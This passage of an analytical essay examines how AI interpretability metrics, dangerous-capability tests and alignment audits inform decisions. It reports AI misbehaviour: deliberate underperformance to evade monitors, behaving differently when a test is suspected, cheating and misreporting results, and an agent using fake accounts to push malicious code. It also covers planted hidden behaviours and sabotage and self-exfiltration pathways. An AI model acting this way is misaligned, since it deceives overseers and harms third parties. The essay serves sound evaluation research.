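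The audit also used artificial data made from 16,384 known features, so Chanin could calculate how well 35 autoencoders had recovered them. A good metric should rank these autoencoders roughly in order of their true quality. SCR's correlation with true quality was 0.65 with 10 deletions and −0.64 with 500. TPP's was about zero with 10. Chanin also built a perfect autoencoder from the known features, and SCR at its standard setting ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained ones. These are failures of construct validity, at least on the artificial data, so more precise measurement would not correct the rankings.

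SCR and TPP only partly resemble a practical task. A developer removing gender bias from a classifier would delete as many features as necessary, then check whether the classifier was fair and accurate enough to use. SCR fixes the number of deletions in advance and gives a relative score, with no threshold for an acceptable classifier. The developer could also use something other than an autoencoder. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that simpler methods beat autoencoders on several of their tasks, so a high score relative to other autoencoders may not be a reason to use one.

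Researchers had a real choice to make with SCR and TPP, since they needed to decide which autoencoder design to develop further. The benchmark was explicitly offered for comparing designs and picking an autoencoder for a task. This counts against the reply, which a defender of the strong thesis could make, that the metrics failed because they had no real decision attached. Stating first how large a difference should change the choice would have given a reason to compare that difference with the noise. But ordinary reliability checks would also have revealed the noise, and having a choice to make did not prevent the validity problems.

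In the same audit, Chanin trained four closely related Matryoshka autoencoders from three random starting points each. Only seven of 34 metrics could confidently distinguish the four versions, and four of those seven were the traditional measures of reconstruction. On several others, a different version scored best from each starting point. The reconstruction metrics are therefore precise, though they may not matter much for any particular use. SCR and TPP are closer to a practical use but measure it badly.

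The most reliable of the other metrics was concept detection on 113 datasets, which tests whether a few features can identify a concept such as the language of a text. An older version with only five datasets was noisier, and the improvement came from more data and better statistics, without any new decision. The newer version still had trouble separating variants of the same design. The audit of training and ranking covered only one language model besides the artificial data.

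These findings also make the case against reconstruction weaker than it appeared in 2025, because SCR and TPP were two of the five measures on which the Matryoshka design did best. Its advantage on the other three still suggests that reconstruction misses something.

### Google DeepMind's change of direction

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, measuring progress mainly by the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity. The team later called this a significant tactical error and judged it would have learned much faster from downstream tasks. It had found designs with lower reconstruction error, but nobody knew how low the error had to be for an autoencoder to be useful, or what a small improvement meant.

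The change began when Smith and colleagues were deciding whether to spend more time on autoencoders. They reasoned that a tool that would eventually help with ambitious goals, such as detecting deception, should already make possible something that was difficult without it. They looked for a task that they could measure objectively, that other people cared about, and where autoencoders had a good chance of success. They chose detecting harmful intent in prompts, some of which were disguised by jailbreaks that the detector had not seen in training.

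The team expected an autoencoder to have an advantage on unfamiliar prompts because a detector that used only a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data. For comparison, the team used a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers. The test set included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to find synonyms for words in a dangerous question.

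The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. A detector using a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data, and one using about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on new ones. Further training on chat data closed only about half the gap between the autoencoder and the linear probe.

The team also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the model's original activity. These did worse on unfamiliar prompts too, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded information needed to recognize harmful intent. A reconstruction score could not have revealed this, because it measures how much the autoencoder loses but not how the loss affects a particular task.

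Autoencoders did help in one way, by revealing accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts, such as whether a prompt ended in brackets. The team corrected these differences before the comparison, which may have helped the linear probe. But the team thought it could have found them without autoencoders, given more time.

Smith and colleagues did not think this result alone justified changing direction, since one failure could mean only that they had picked an unsuitable task. They gave more weight to the pattern across several projects. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods could match autoencoders at tasks where autoencoders had looked promising, including spotting poor-quality data. Other groups got disappointing results using autoencoders to steer models or remove knowledge. The evidence is less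 independent than the number of papers suggests, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both the Google DeepMind study and the Kantamneni study.

*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the latter study, also warns that even though newer designs have improved reconstruction, it may be a poor guide to the tasks people care about. Among explanation metrics, this is the best support for the strong thesis, because researchers kept improving a score for which nobody had stated a useful level, and they learned little from the improvements about whether the tool worked. It is weaker evidence of drift, because reconstruction may have been an equally poor guide to usefulness before researchers put more and more effort into improving it.

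Google DeepMind's team could learn something from a downstream task without predicting every use of autoencoders. It needed a plausible use, a strong alternative and a decision that the comparison could influence. The team still values autoencoders for finding things nobody knew to look for, which could make them useful in alignment audits. A test of harmful-intent detection gives little information about that use, because the researchers already knew what they wanted to detect.

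Downstream tasks can become bad targets too. The team gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when the model's internal reasoning states an intention to lie. The detector could score very well on a benchmark full of such statements but miss a model that deceives people more subtly. The team therefore recommends regularly checking for ways a task could diverge from the real goal and replacing the task when it does. The team also allows for curiosity-driven research, although some researchers think that even a loose requirement to show practical results would discourage the most important discoveries.

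## Tests for dangerous capabilities

Companies have tied decisions to dangerous-capability tests, whereas for years nobody had to act on most explanation metrics. Under OpenAI's framework, a model that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm has "High" biological capability, and OpenAI applies stronger safeguards to it. If naming a decision is enough to keep a test informative, these tests should have stayed informative.

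### From a feared harm to a test score

Nobody can test a biological attack, so evaluators work through a chain of substitutes.

| Step | Example from biology | Where it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | A novice uses a model to prepare an attack | Evaluators overlook another kind of attacker or another route |
| Bottleneck skill | Working out why a laboratory procedure failed | Something else is holding attackers back |
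| Proxy task | Written questions about failed procedures | A model passes but is little use in a laboratory, or fails and is still useful |
| Elicitation | Testing a version trained not to refuse | The test misses abilities that an attacker, or the model itself, could use |
| Threshold | The score of a strong human expert | Crossing it doesn't correspond to any change in risk |
| Action | Adding safeguards before release | The developer would do the same after any score |

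OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes TroubleshootingBench, a test that follows this chain. Scientists with doctorates wrote down 52 procedures they had used themselves, altering any that came from publications. For each procedure they wrote three questions in which a subtle mistake leads to a bad result, and the model has to find the mistake. Twelve other experts took the test, and OpenAI used the 80th-percentile expert's score, 36.4%, as its threshold. Astra scored 48%, or 63% after an adjustment for refusals. These scores are too high to rule out danger, but they don't show that a novice with Astra could finish the laboratory work.

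Thresholds are particularly hard to defend. In *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds*, a talk about work with a team at Anthropic, Duvenaud describes months of trying to set them for narrow tasks such as persuading someone to give to charity. These tasks could be trivial or impossible depending on the setup. The team also had to decide which combination of hacking, planning and social engineering would be dangerous, and it could not find an answer it could defend.

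The team then built four tests of a model's ability to sabotage work or evade oversight, and worked backward from a year of use to an acceptable success rate for sabotage. Suppose a model has 200,000 independent chances to sabotage something in a year, and the developer accepts a 1% risk that any attempt succeeds. The success rate per chance must then be below about 1 in 20 million, which would take roughly 60 million runs without successful sabotage to demonstrate. A developer can't show this by testing the model alone, so it also needs evidence about the oversight that would catch an attempt. The team's tests of sabotaged decisions and code therefore include an overseer, but Duvenaud acknowledges that they still don't settle where the thresholds should be.

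### The assumptions behind a reassuring score

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart list three assumptions that must hold for a low score to show that an existing model is safe. Evaluators must have considered every relevant threat, chosen valid proxy tasks, and drawn out the model's full ability. Tests from the two years since provide evidence about all three assumptions.

OpenAI tried to check the first assumption with GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026. It asked two pandemic experts to look for sensitive, unpublished ideas about biological threats, using open-ended prompts that a non-specialist adversary might try. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes their verdict that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative threats. This is mildly reassuring about misuse, though two people can't search every possibility.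 The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face counts against the assumption for AI systems acting on their own. OpenAI's agents found a route out of a test, and OpenAI had to add strict controls to its training and evaluations afterward.

Proxy tests have not always measured the capability they were meant to measure. One of OpenAI's older biology tests gave the model five candidate proteins and asked which would bind to a target. Only one ever did, a fact that was supposed to be hidden from the model. Some early versions of Astra inferred it from a label in the test's software that contained "single_true". With that information, a model could score 20% by picking one candidate at random, against a threshold of 30%. The final version still scored 0%. Another test scored DNA designs with a predictive model instead of laboratory results, so an AI could raise its score by copying the predictive model's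 mistakes. OpenAI retired both tests.

One of the newer tests comes with the kind of argument Barnett and Thiergart ask for. The model is given measurements for about half of a protein's mutations and predicts the rest. OpenAI reasons that this is more constrained than open-ended biological design, so a model that does badly at it probably has limited ability at the dangerous task. That is plausible when the concern is someone designing something new, but a low score is little evidence about whether the model could help someone with a threat that already exists.

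Developers have made progress on elicitation by testing "helpful-only" models, which aren't trained to refuse requests. Ordinary attackers can't get these models, so evaluators should see more of a model's ability than attackers do. But mundane problems can still lower a score. When SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested an OpenAI agent in 2025, the agent began giving answers after about 15 seconds instead of doing long research, and it scored lower than an older model on some questions.

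Deliberate underperformance is more worrying. OpenAI found that Astra, when pushed to evade monitoring, could do badly on tests on purpose without its monitors noticing. Evaluators therefore can't rely on reading the model's reasoning to rule out deliberate underperformance, though the finding doesn't show that Astra does this uninstructed.

Developers also use tests to predict whether the next model will be dangerous. They look for precursor capabilities, which are skills they expect a model to acquire before the dangerous ones. *Declare and Justify* lists seven assumptions behind this:

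1. Evaluators have considered the threats that future models could pose.
2. The proxy tasks measure the precursor capabilities.
3. A model can't become dangerous without acquiring those capabilities first.
4. Evaluators draw out the model's full performance on them.
5. The gap between the precursors and the danger is large enough to give a warning.
6. Evaluators track everything that makes models more capable.
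7. Their forecasts are accurate.

The gap has varied greatly between fields. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 9, 2026) rated the company's best model High in cybersecurity, and eight weeks later OpenAI released Astra with a Critical rating. In biology, OpenAI first gave a High rating in July 2025 and had still not given a Critical one 16 months later. Barnett and Thiergart define the gap by computing power rather than time, so these dates don't measure it directly. Still, eight weeks is very little time to prepare stronger safeguards.

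Forecasting from scores also looks difficult, because new flagship models don't always score higher than their predecessors. On SecureBio's test of highly specialized biology, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 67.6% and GPT-6 Astra scored 61.6%. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found a further decline for the newest model, although it did slightly better on virology.

### How the biology tests became too easy

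In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run code. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) compares the agent with people on three sets of laboratory questions.

| Test | Result for ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 350 questions | Above the average human score of 40% |
| Errors in published procedures, 108 questions | Below the median expert's 42% |
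| Know-how that people usually learn from practice or colleagues | Above the 80th-percentile expert's 63%, but below the expert consensus of 80% |

The virology test had almost stopped being useful for ruling out danger, because every model in the comparison, including the much older GPT-4o, beat the average human. On the third test, the conclusion depended on whether the model had to beat a very good expert or the experts' consensus.

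The second test was still hard enough, but its result was sensitive to contamination from models finding answers online. OpenAI had earlier reported that its o3 model scored 43%, just above the median expert. After the company removed more of this contamination, o3 fell below the median. A developer with a strict rule based on that median would have reached opposite conclusions before and after the correction.

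By late 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored about 61% on SecureBio's virology test, far above the expert baseline of 21.6%. The score excludes questions the model refused, so it measures what the model knows rather than what the public can get from it. OpenAI is considering retiring TroubleshootingBench too, although that benchmark uses only unpublished procedures.

These tests were tied to a decision, but they still stopped being useful. Models got better at answering the questions, until a harmless model and a dangerous one would both have passed. That improvement is enough to explain the problem without drift or Campbell's law.

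### Testing whether models help people

OpenAI's High threshold concerns how much a model helps a novice, so a human uplift study measures this more directly than a quiz does. Researchers randomly give some people the model and others only ordinary internet access, then compare how many in each group complete a harmless version of the task.

Such studies need a lot of people. If 10% succeed without the model and 20% with it, researchers need about 200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Training and supervising 400 novices in a laboratory takes so long that the developer may have released a better model by the end. A smaller study could easily find no significant difference even if the model doubled the success rate.

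For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI used a quicker substitute. Seven experts each spent three to five hours with a helpful-only version and rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience, but that novices would still need practical skills and judgment. The model also made mistakes that could lead a semi-experienced person to waste months of work and thousands of dollars.

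This helps identify the bottleneck, but there was no comparison group, and the experts were guessing how other people would cope. An expert may also recognize a bad answer that a novice would follow.

A more recent test suggests that knowing the answers is different from running a project. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 decisions from real laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics. They gave AI agents the evidence available at the time, asked them to choose the next step, and graded each answer on 20 to 22 points based on what the laboratory had decided. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, earned about 41% of the points. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one.

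One-sentence hints showed that the agents often had the necessary knowledge. The low scores are therefore more reassuring about a novice, who wouldn't know what hint to give, than about an experienced scientist. The evidence is limited, since Gamow Labs created the benchmark and ran each agent only once per task. A laboratory's actual decision also may not have been the only good one.

OpenAI had another outside group, Sequitur Research, test GPT-6.2 Astra on several weeks of simulated laboratory work with harmless organisms. The model had to design the experiment, operate instruments and recover from mistakes without further guidance. According to the passages Turner quotes, OpenAI doesn't yet have a threshold for a worrying result. Like *LabBench*, this simulation measures what an AI can do alone, so neither can show how much using an AI helps a person.

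### The precautionary decisions of 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against help with biological and other weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for those safeguards, though it had not established this.

OpenAI made a similar choice two months later. It rated ChatGPT agent High in biology while saying it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. It then treated GPT-5's reasoning model the same way.

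In these cases the developers acted because the tests had not shown that the models were safe, which is reasonable when the burden of safeguards is small compared with the possible harm. OpenAI also reasoned that its earlier models were already close to the threshold, and that several improvements that each looked minor could together push a model past it. If five successive models each raise a novice's chance of success by 20%, the chance ends up about 2.5 times as high, but comparing each model only with its predecessor would miss this.

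A precautionary rating is hard to undo. Once the tests are so easy that they can't rule out danger in a capable model, running them again can't change its rating. By July 2026 OpenAI was treating all three versions of GPT-5.6 as High in biology, including Luna, the cheapest. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) noted that GPT-6.2, which arrived in November, scored slightly lower than its predecessor on the High-level biology tests. Its rating stayed at High. For OpenAI's flagship models, only the tests for the Critical level could still change a decision.

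### Threshold tests and informational tests for GPT-6.2

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) groups its capability tests by how the company used them. In biology, one group assesses the High threshold, another assesses the Critical threshold, and a third is headed "Additional informational assessments". Cybersecurity and AI self-improvement each have one threshold group and one informational group.

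The September system card for GPT-6 Astra sorted the main biology tests by threshold. It put TroubleshootingBench under High and four tests of predicting laboratory results under Critical. All of these were still in use on October 30, when OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) listed them, so the threshold groups for GPT-6.2 are probably much the same. The tests that OpenAI calls exploratory fit naturally in the informational group. Besides the laboratory simulation, these include Bio-Probe, in which the model estimates whether an experiment will support a hypothesis, and EUREKA-Bench, in which it invents new methods for computational biology.

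A Critical rating in biology would have required stronger results on tests like these:

| What the model predicts | Indicative Critical threshold | Best score from GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Whether variants of a virus used in gene therapy assemble properly | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| How mutations change a protein's function | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Whether certain viruses can enter cells | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Which mutations appear as a bacterial virus evolves (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

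OpenAI surveyed 14 outside experts to help set the last three thresholds. It says that setting them was difficult and expects to change them. It calls all four thresholds "indicative", so crossing one would be a reason to consider a Critical rating but wouldn't automatically trigger it. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 shows slight overall progress on the Critical-level tests. He doubts that the model deserves a Critical rating but isn't confident, partly because the model might be deliberately underperforming.

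OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement and placed its sibling, GPT-6.2 Sol, below that threshold. Astra was the first model with that rating that OpenAI released to the public.

Labeling the laboratory simulation as exploratory makes clear that a low score shouldn't reassure anyone, because nobody knows yet what score would be dangerous. An exploratory test can move into a threshold group once evaluators understand its scores.

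A developer could wait for the results and then call an alarming test informational. OpenAI's handling of the two biology tests it retired in September is some evidence against this. It was working on their replacements before it began testing Astra, and it still published Astra's scores on the old tests. Astra scored 0% on one test, which had a threshold of 30%, and 11% on the other, which had a threshold of 90%, so retiring them did not remove an inconvenient result. Publishing the groups before testing would be better evidence.

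One outside test of GPT-6.2 led to a change before release, though it concerned safeguards rather than capability. SecureBio asked the model to help evade the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. With OpenAI's separate filters switched off, an early version of GPT-6.2 refused only 2.1% of these requests, while previous models had refused all of them. SecureBio reported this on October 30, and OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request. The versions with full safeguards had already blocked the requests, so the fix matters mainly when someone gets around the filters or has permission to use the model without them. The test was useful because its result pointed to a specific repair and came more than two weeks before the launch.

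### Cybersecurity

Evaluators can test hacking more directly than biological harm, because a model can attack real software on an isolated computer. Success is also easier to judge, since the attack either works or doesn't.

The tests have quickly become outdated. In July 2025, ChatGPT agent made little progress in a simulated attack on a small online retailer unless OpenAI gave it part of the solution. By September 2026, OpenAI had retired its capture-the-flag problems and another benchmark it had used to assess the High level, because they had become too easy.

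A working attack can be misleading evidence. In one ExploitBench task, OpenAI gave Astra a description of a known flaw and the code that fixed it. Astra couldn't exploit that flaw, so it used a different published one from memory. This shows skill, but not the ability to find new flaws. Tests can also understate a model's abilities. On a benchmark of 183 flaws, the public scoring program couldn't reliably trace an attack to its cause, which limited how high scores could go and could have made a dangerous model look safer.

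The evidence for Astra's Critical rating was also mixed. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in OpenAI's own assessment, the model built a working attack on the hardened core of an operating system in less than 12 hours. Irregular, an outside laboratory, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

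A verified attack still counts despite failures on other targets. But one version of the Critical threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, and a few successes don't show how many the model could attack. OpenAI had to use its judgment and chose the higher rating.

### General benchmarks as partial evidence

Most public benchmarks of hacking, biology or programming aren't tied to a particular decision. Their defenders can reply that a single score may still be useful overall because it provides weak evidence for many decisions. Even Barnett and Thiergart, who doubt that tests can show a model is safe, think evaluations can be useful for advancing the science of AI, warning society about coming changes, and establishing shared facts among people who disagree about regulation.

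The decision theory partly supports this defense. Suppose a benchmark score raises the estimated probability that a model is dangerous from 10% to 20%. A developer who would add safeguards at 5% has already done so, and one who would wait for 50% does nothing. A regulator with a threshold of 15% changes its decision. A score is more likely to change someone's decision when more people use it and their thresholds vary more.

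General benchmarks also make it possible to compare models from different developers, which a test built for one company's threshold usually doesn't. One SecureBio chart shows virology scores since late 2023 for models from several developers. A government could use that chart to decide which developers to examine more closely, even though no score on it proves that a model is dangerous.

But weak evidence adds up only if the pieces are independent. Ren and colleagues found that many benchmarks largely reflect general ability, so high scores on five of them may be little more informative than a high score on one. Low scores are also poor evidence that a model isn't dangerous, because nobody has shown that a model must do well on these benchmarks before it can cause harm.

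The strongest argument for a cheap general benchmark is that it can help a developer decide when to pay for a better test. Testing a model on expert-level attacks against hardened software is expensive, and a developer can't do it for every version of every model. A sharp rise in scores on a public hacking benchmark is a good reason to start that testing, even if nobody designed the benchmark for this purpose. This works only while models still have room to improve their scores.

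## Alignment audits

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had a measured rate of 0% on the company's tests for misaligned behavior. This was lower than the rate for earlier Claude models, partly because the model recognized the tests. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with that recognition, the rate rose to about 8%.

Neither number measures how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in ordinary use. The 0% comes from a model that could tell it was in a test, and the 8% from a model whose internals researchers had altered, which may have changed its behavior in other ways. More runs wouldn't have helped if the model could recognize those as tests too.

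The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into auditing models for worrying tendencies before deployment, monitoring them during use, and investigating incidents afterward. Only the audit happens early enough to affect whether anyone uses the model. Auditors question the model, place it in invented situations where it could do harm, and sometimes examine its internal activity.

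### Why the decision is harder to state

One success can prove that a model has a capability, but one bad act in an invented scenario is much weaker evidence of a tendency, because the model might never act that way in real use. Good behavior in a thousand scenarios doesn't rule out a tendency to misbehave either, since the model may do so in a situation no auditor thought of.

To state the decision in advance, a developer would have to specify a behavior, how often it can be tolerated, and in what circumstances. These limits depend on the product. A tendency to flatter people is a nuisance in a coding tool but could be dangerous in a service that advises people in a crisis.

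A worrying audit is also harder to act on than a worrying capability result. A developer can respond to the capability result by adding safeguards without changing the model, but the obvious response to the audit is to train the tendency away. If the developer keeps training until the audit finds nothing, it may only have taught the model to behave well during that audit, and it can no longer use the audit as evidence. It could avoid this by keeping some tests out of the training process and using them only for the final decision.

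### How often models recognize tests

Anthropic now tracks evaluation awareness inside its models. An investigator reviews each audit transcript with interpretability tools, and a judge scores from 1 to 10 how far the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that affect what it did. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence connects the awareness to a concrete choice. Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, scored 6 or more on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5 (quoted in cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*).

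UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) reports a much higher figure of 96% for how often a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The two figures are compatible, because a model can consider the possibility without acting on it. OpenAI's newer models can also often recognize tests, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

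An audit's error depends on how much suspicion changes the model's behavior, which neither percentage measures. Suppose a model misbehaves 8% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. If it is suspicious in 43% of an audit's scenarios, the audit measures a rate of 4.6%, and if it is suspicious in 96% of them, the audit measures 0.3%. But if the model behaves the same way whatever it suspects, the audit is accurate even when the model recognizes every scenario as a test. cheema calls this property evaluation invariance, and complains that Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, awareness changes the model's behavior.

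*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured the change directly in a small experiment. The experiment gave Claude Fable 5.2, which shares a system card with Mythos 5.2, a task designed to tempt it into cheating. Some runs added a line at the start of the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior.

| Model | Cheating without the extra line | Cheating with the extra line |
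|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The new model cheats about an eighth as often as the old one in runs with the extra line, and 60% as often in runs without it. Both comparisons show an improvement, but a developer deciding how closely to monitor Fable 5.2 would reach different conclusions from them.

Fable 5.2 also did well on a wider set of tempting tasks, cheating about 10% of the time on average, while Opus 5.5 cheated about 30% of the time. But Fable 5.2 did cheat on a task from an ordinary programming benchmark whose scoring had an accidental flaw. Some of its cheating was easy to miss because its descriptions of its solutions gave slightly different numbers from the ones in its code, and peralice at first mistook these cases for errors by the automatic grader. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

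Suspecting that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 real internet access and a capture-the-flag problem on a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code.

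*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in simulation for UK AISI. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A sincere belief that nothing was real therefore can't explain all of the attacks. The paper reports similar results in models from other developers, and recommends that evaluators treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model mentions a simulation in its reasoning.

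When a model suspects it is being tested, evaluators should give good behavior less weight than bad behavior. Good behavior is then weak evidence about what the model would do elsewhere, but if the model attacks someone anyway, that still shows it will attack on a flimsy excuse.

Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in these tests. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether the cause is better training or greater awareness of being tested. A developer could reasonably give the newer models more freedom if the cause is training, but if it is awareness, the developer has learned little about how the models would behave outside a test.

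### Finding behaviors that researchers planted

Auditors can't tell how much they missed in an ordinary model, because nobody knows what was there to find. Researchers get around this by planting a behavior in a model and checking whether an auditor finds it.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models for *AuditBench*. They chose 14 behaviors, including flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, favoring Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. They trained each behavior into models using either conversations that demonstrate it or 40,000 invented documents that describe it. The models readily disclosed their behaviors when asked, so the researchers used two methods to train them to conceal the behaviors. One method showed the model answers that revealed nothing. The other also penalized disclosures,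 and produced models that were harder to audit.

The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model, then made ten guesses about the hidden behavior. It succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Share of runs that found the behavior |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
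| User sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Any of these three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

In text completion, the audited model continues raw text outside the usual chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. In prefilling, the auditor writes the opening words of the model's reply. The helper is a second model that produces many varied prompts for the tool. Honesty steering alters the audited model's internal activity to make the model more honest.

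The underlying methods could reveal a lot, but the tools made no difference without the helper, partly because the agent often ignored them. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never used it. When it could prefill a reply, it often chose words that the model would probably have said anyway.

Other tools distracted the agent. Honesty steering often produced false confessions from models, which the agent then pursued. Petri's summaries helped it find one behavior, deferring to users who are wrong, in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone. But with the summaries, the agent investigated less on its own and found a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, down from 60.

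The agent also failed to draw conclusions from good evidence. One model had learned to fake solutions to impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. A sparse autoencoder revealed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a strong hint. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behavior.

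Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. They had refined the tools by quickly checking whether the output was informative about the hidden behavior, because a full investigation for every design choice would have taken too long. But the agent often failed to get the right answer even when the output was informative. Like the experiment on judging food, this supports the weak form of the decision-first thesis, because the tools that did best on the convenient test were not the ones that did best in the practical job.

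Tools that read the model's internals did best on the easiest targets. On models that had learned their behavior from documents and had weaker secrecy training, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger secrecy training, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone. In the most favorable example for sparse autoencoders, the agent found a model's opposition to AI regulation in eight of 16 runs, compared with one of 16 without them. However, this was one of the 12 models the researchers had used to develop their tools, and two of the tools with a helper found the behavior in 15 of 16 runs.

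### What planted behaviors can and cannot show

A planted behavior is a positive control for an audit. If auditors often miss behaviors that researchers planted, finding nothing in a new model is no good reason to feel reassured.

If an audit catches 58% of bad models and never raises a false alarm, a clean result would cut the odds that a model is bad by a factor of 2.4. The hardest models in AuditBench had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training in secrecy. The agent's average success rate on these models across tools was 22.2%, so a clean result would cut the odds by a factor of only 1.3. An audit by a large developer should do better than Haiku 4.5, a small model, but how much better is unknown.

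AuditBench can't show how often an audit raises a false alarm. Every one of its models has a planted behavior, and the agent must always make ten guesses, so it can't report that it found nothing. This design suits the benchmark's purpose, which is to compare tools. A developer deciding whether to deploy a model would also need to run the same audit on ordinary models and count the problems the agent reports. Those counts would still be hard to interpret, because ordinary models have flaws of their own. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their agent may have found real problems in the underlying model that were scored as wrong answers.

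Planted behaviors may be easier to find than natural ones because they come from a short period of narrow training, which tends to leave a small, recognizable trace inside the model, while a natural tendency may develop gradually over all of training. But planted behaviors could also be harder to find, since the researchers trained these models not to confess, whereas a natural bad habit, such as cheating on programming tasks, may be visible to anyone who reads enough transcripts.

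Audit success varied so much across AuditBench's models that there is reason to doubt any one success rate applies to a tendency that arose naturally. The researchers changed only how they planted and concealed the same 14 behaviors, yet average success ranged from 51.3% for the easiest kind of model to 22.2% for the hardest. They recommend testing auditing tools on many kinds of model, because nobody knows which kind future systems will resemble.

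### Anthropic's argument in August 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, uses audits as part of an argument about models already in use. It mainly concerns Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable system, Model 2, which only Anthropic's staff can use. By August, staff were using Model 2 heavily, including to write software and generate training data, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

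A model with access to an organization's systems could tamper with those systems, or with the organization's decisions, in a way that makes serious harm more likely later. For example, it could sabotage safety research, poison the training data of future models, or copy itself to outside computers. Anthropic lists eight such pathways and makes eight numbered claims.

| Claim | Main support |
|---|---|
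| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | In tests, models are bad at reasoning and acting without leaving visible signs |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Misbehavior seen so far served the task at hand |
| 3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Earlier models, training experiments, the training process and the alignment assessment |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low | Similar evidence, with less confidence |
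| 5. Catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment is likely to be mitigated | A model would need many attempts, and monitoring would catch at least one |
| 6. Catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is somewhat likely to be mitigated | Limited, so the argument depends more on Claim 3 |
| 7. Threat modeling is sufficient | The eight pathways cover the routes Anthropic could think of |
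| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Hiding a backdoor is difficult, and few people have a motive |

Pervasive misalignment affects many kinds of input, so training or testing should reveal it. Context-dependent misalignment appears only in circumstances narrow enough for tests to miss. For known misalignment and for each of these two unknown kinds, Anthropic breaks the risk down in the same way:

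risk = chance that it exists × harm if it exists × share of the harm that nobody prevents

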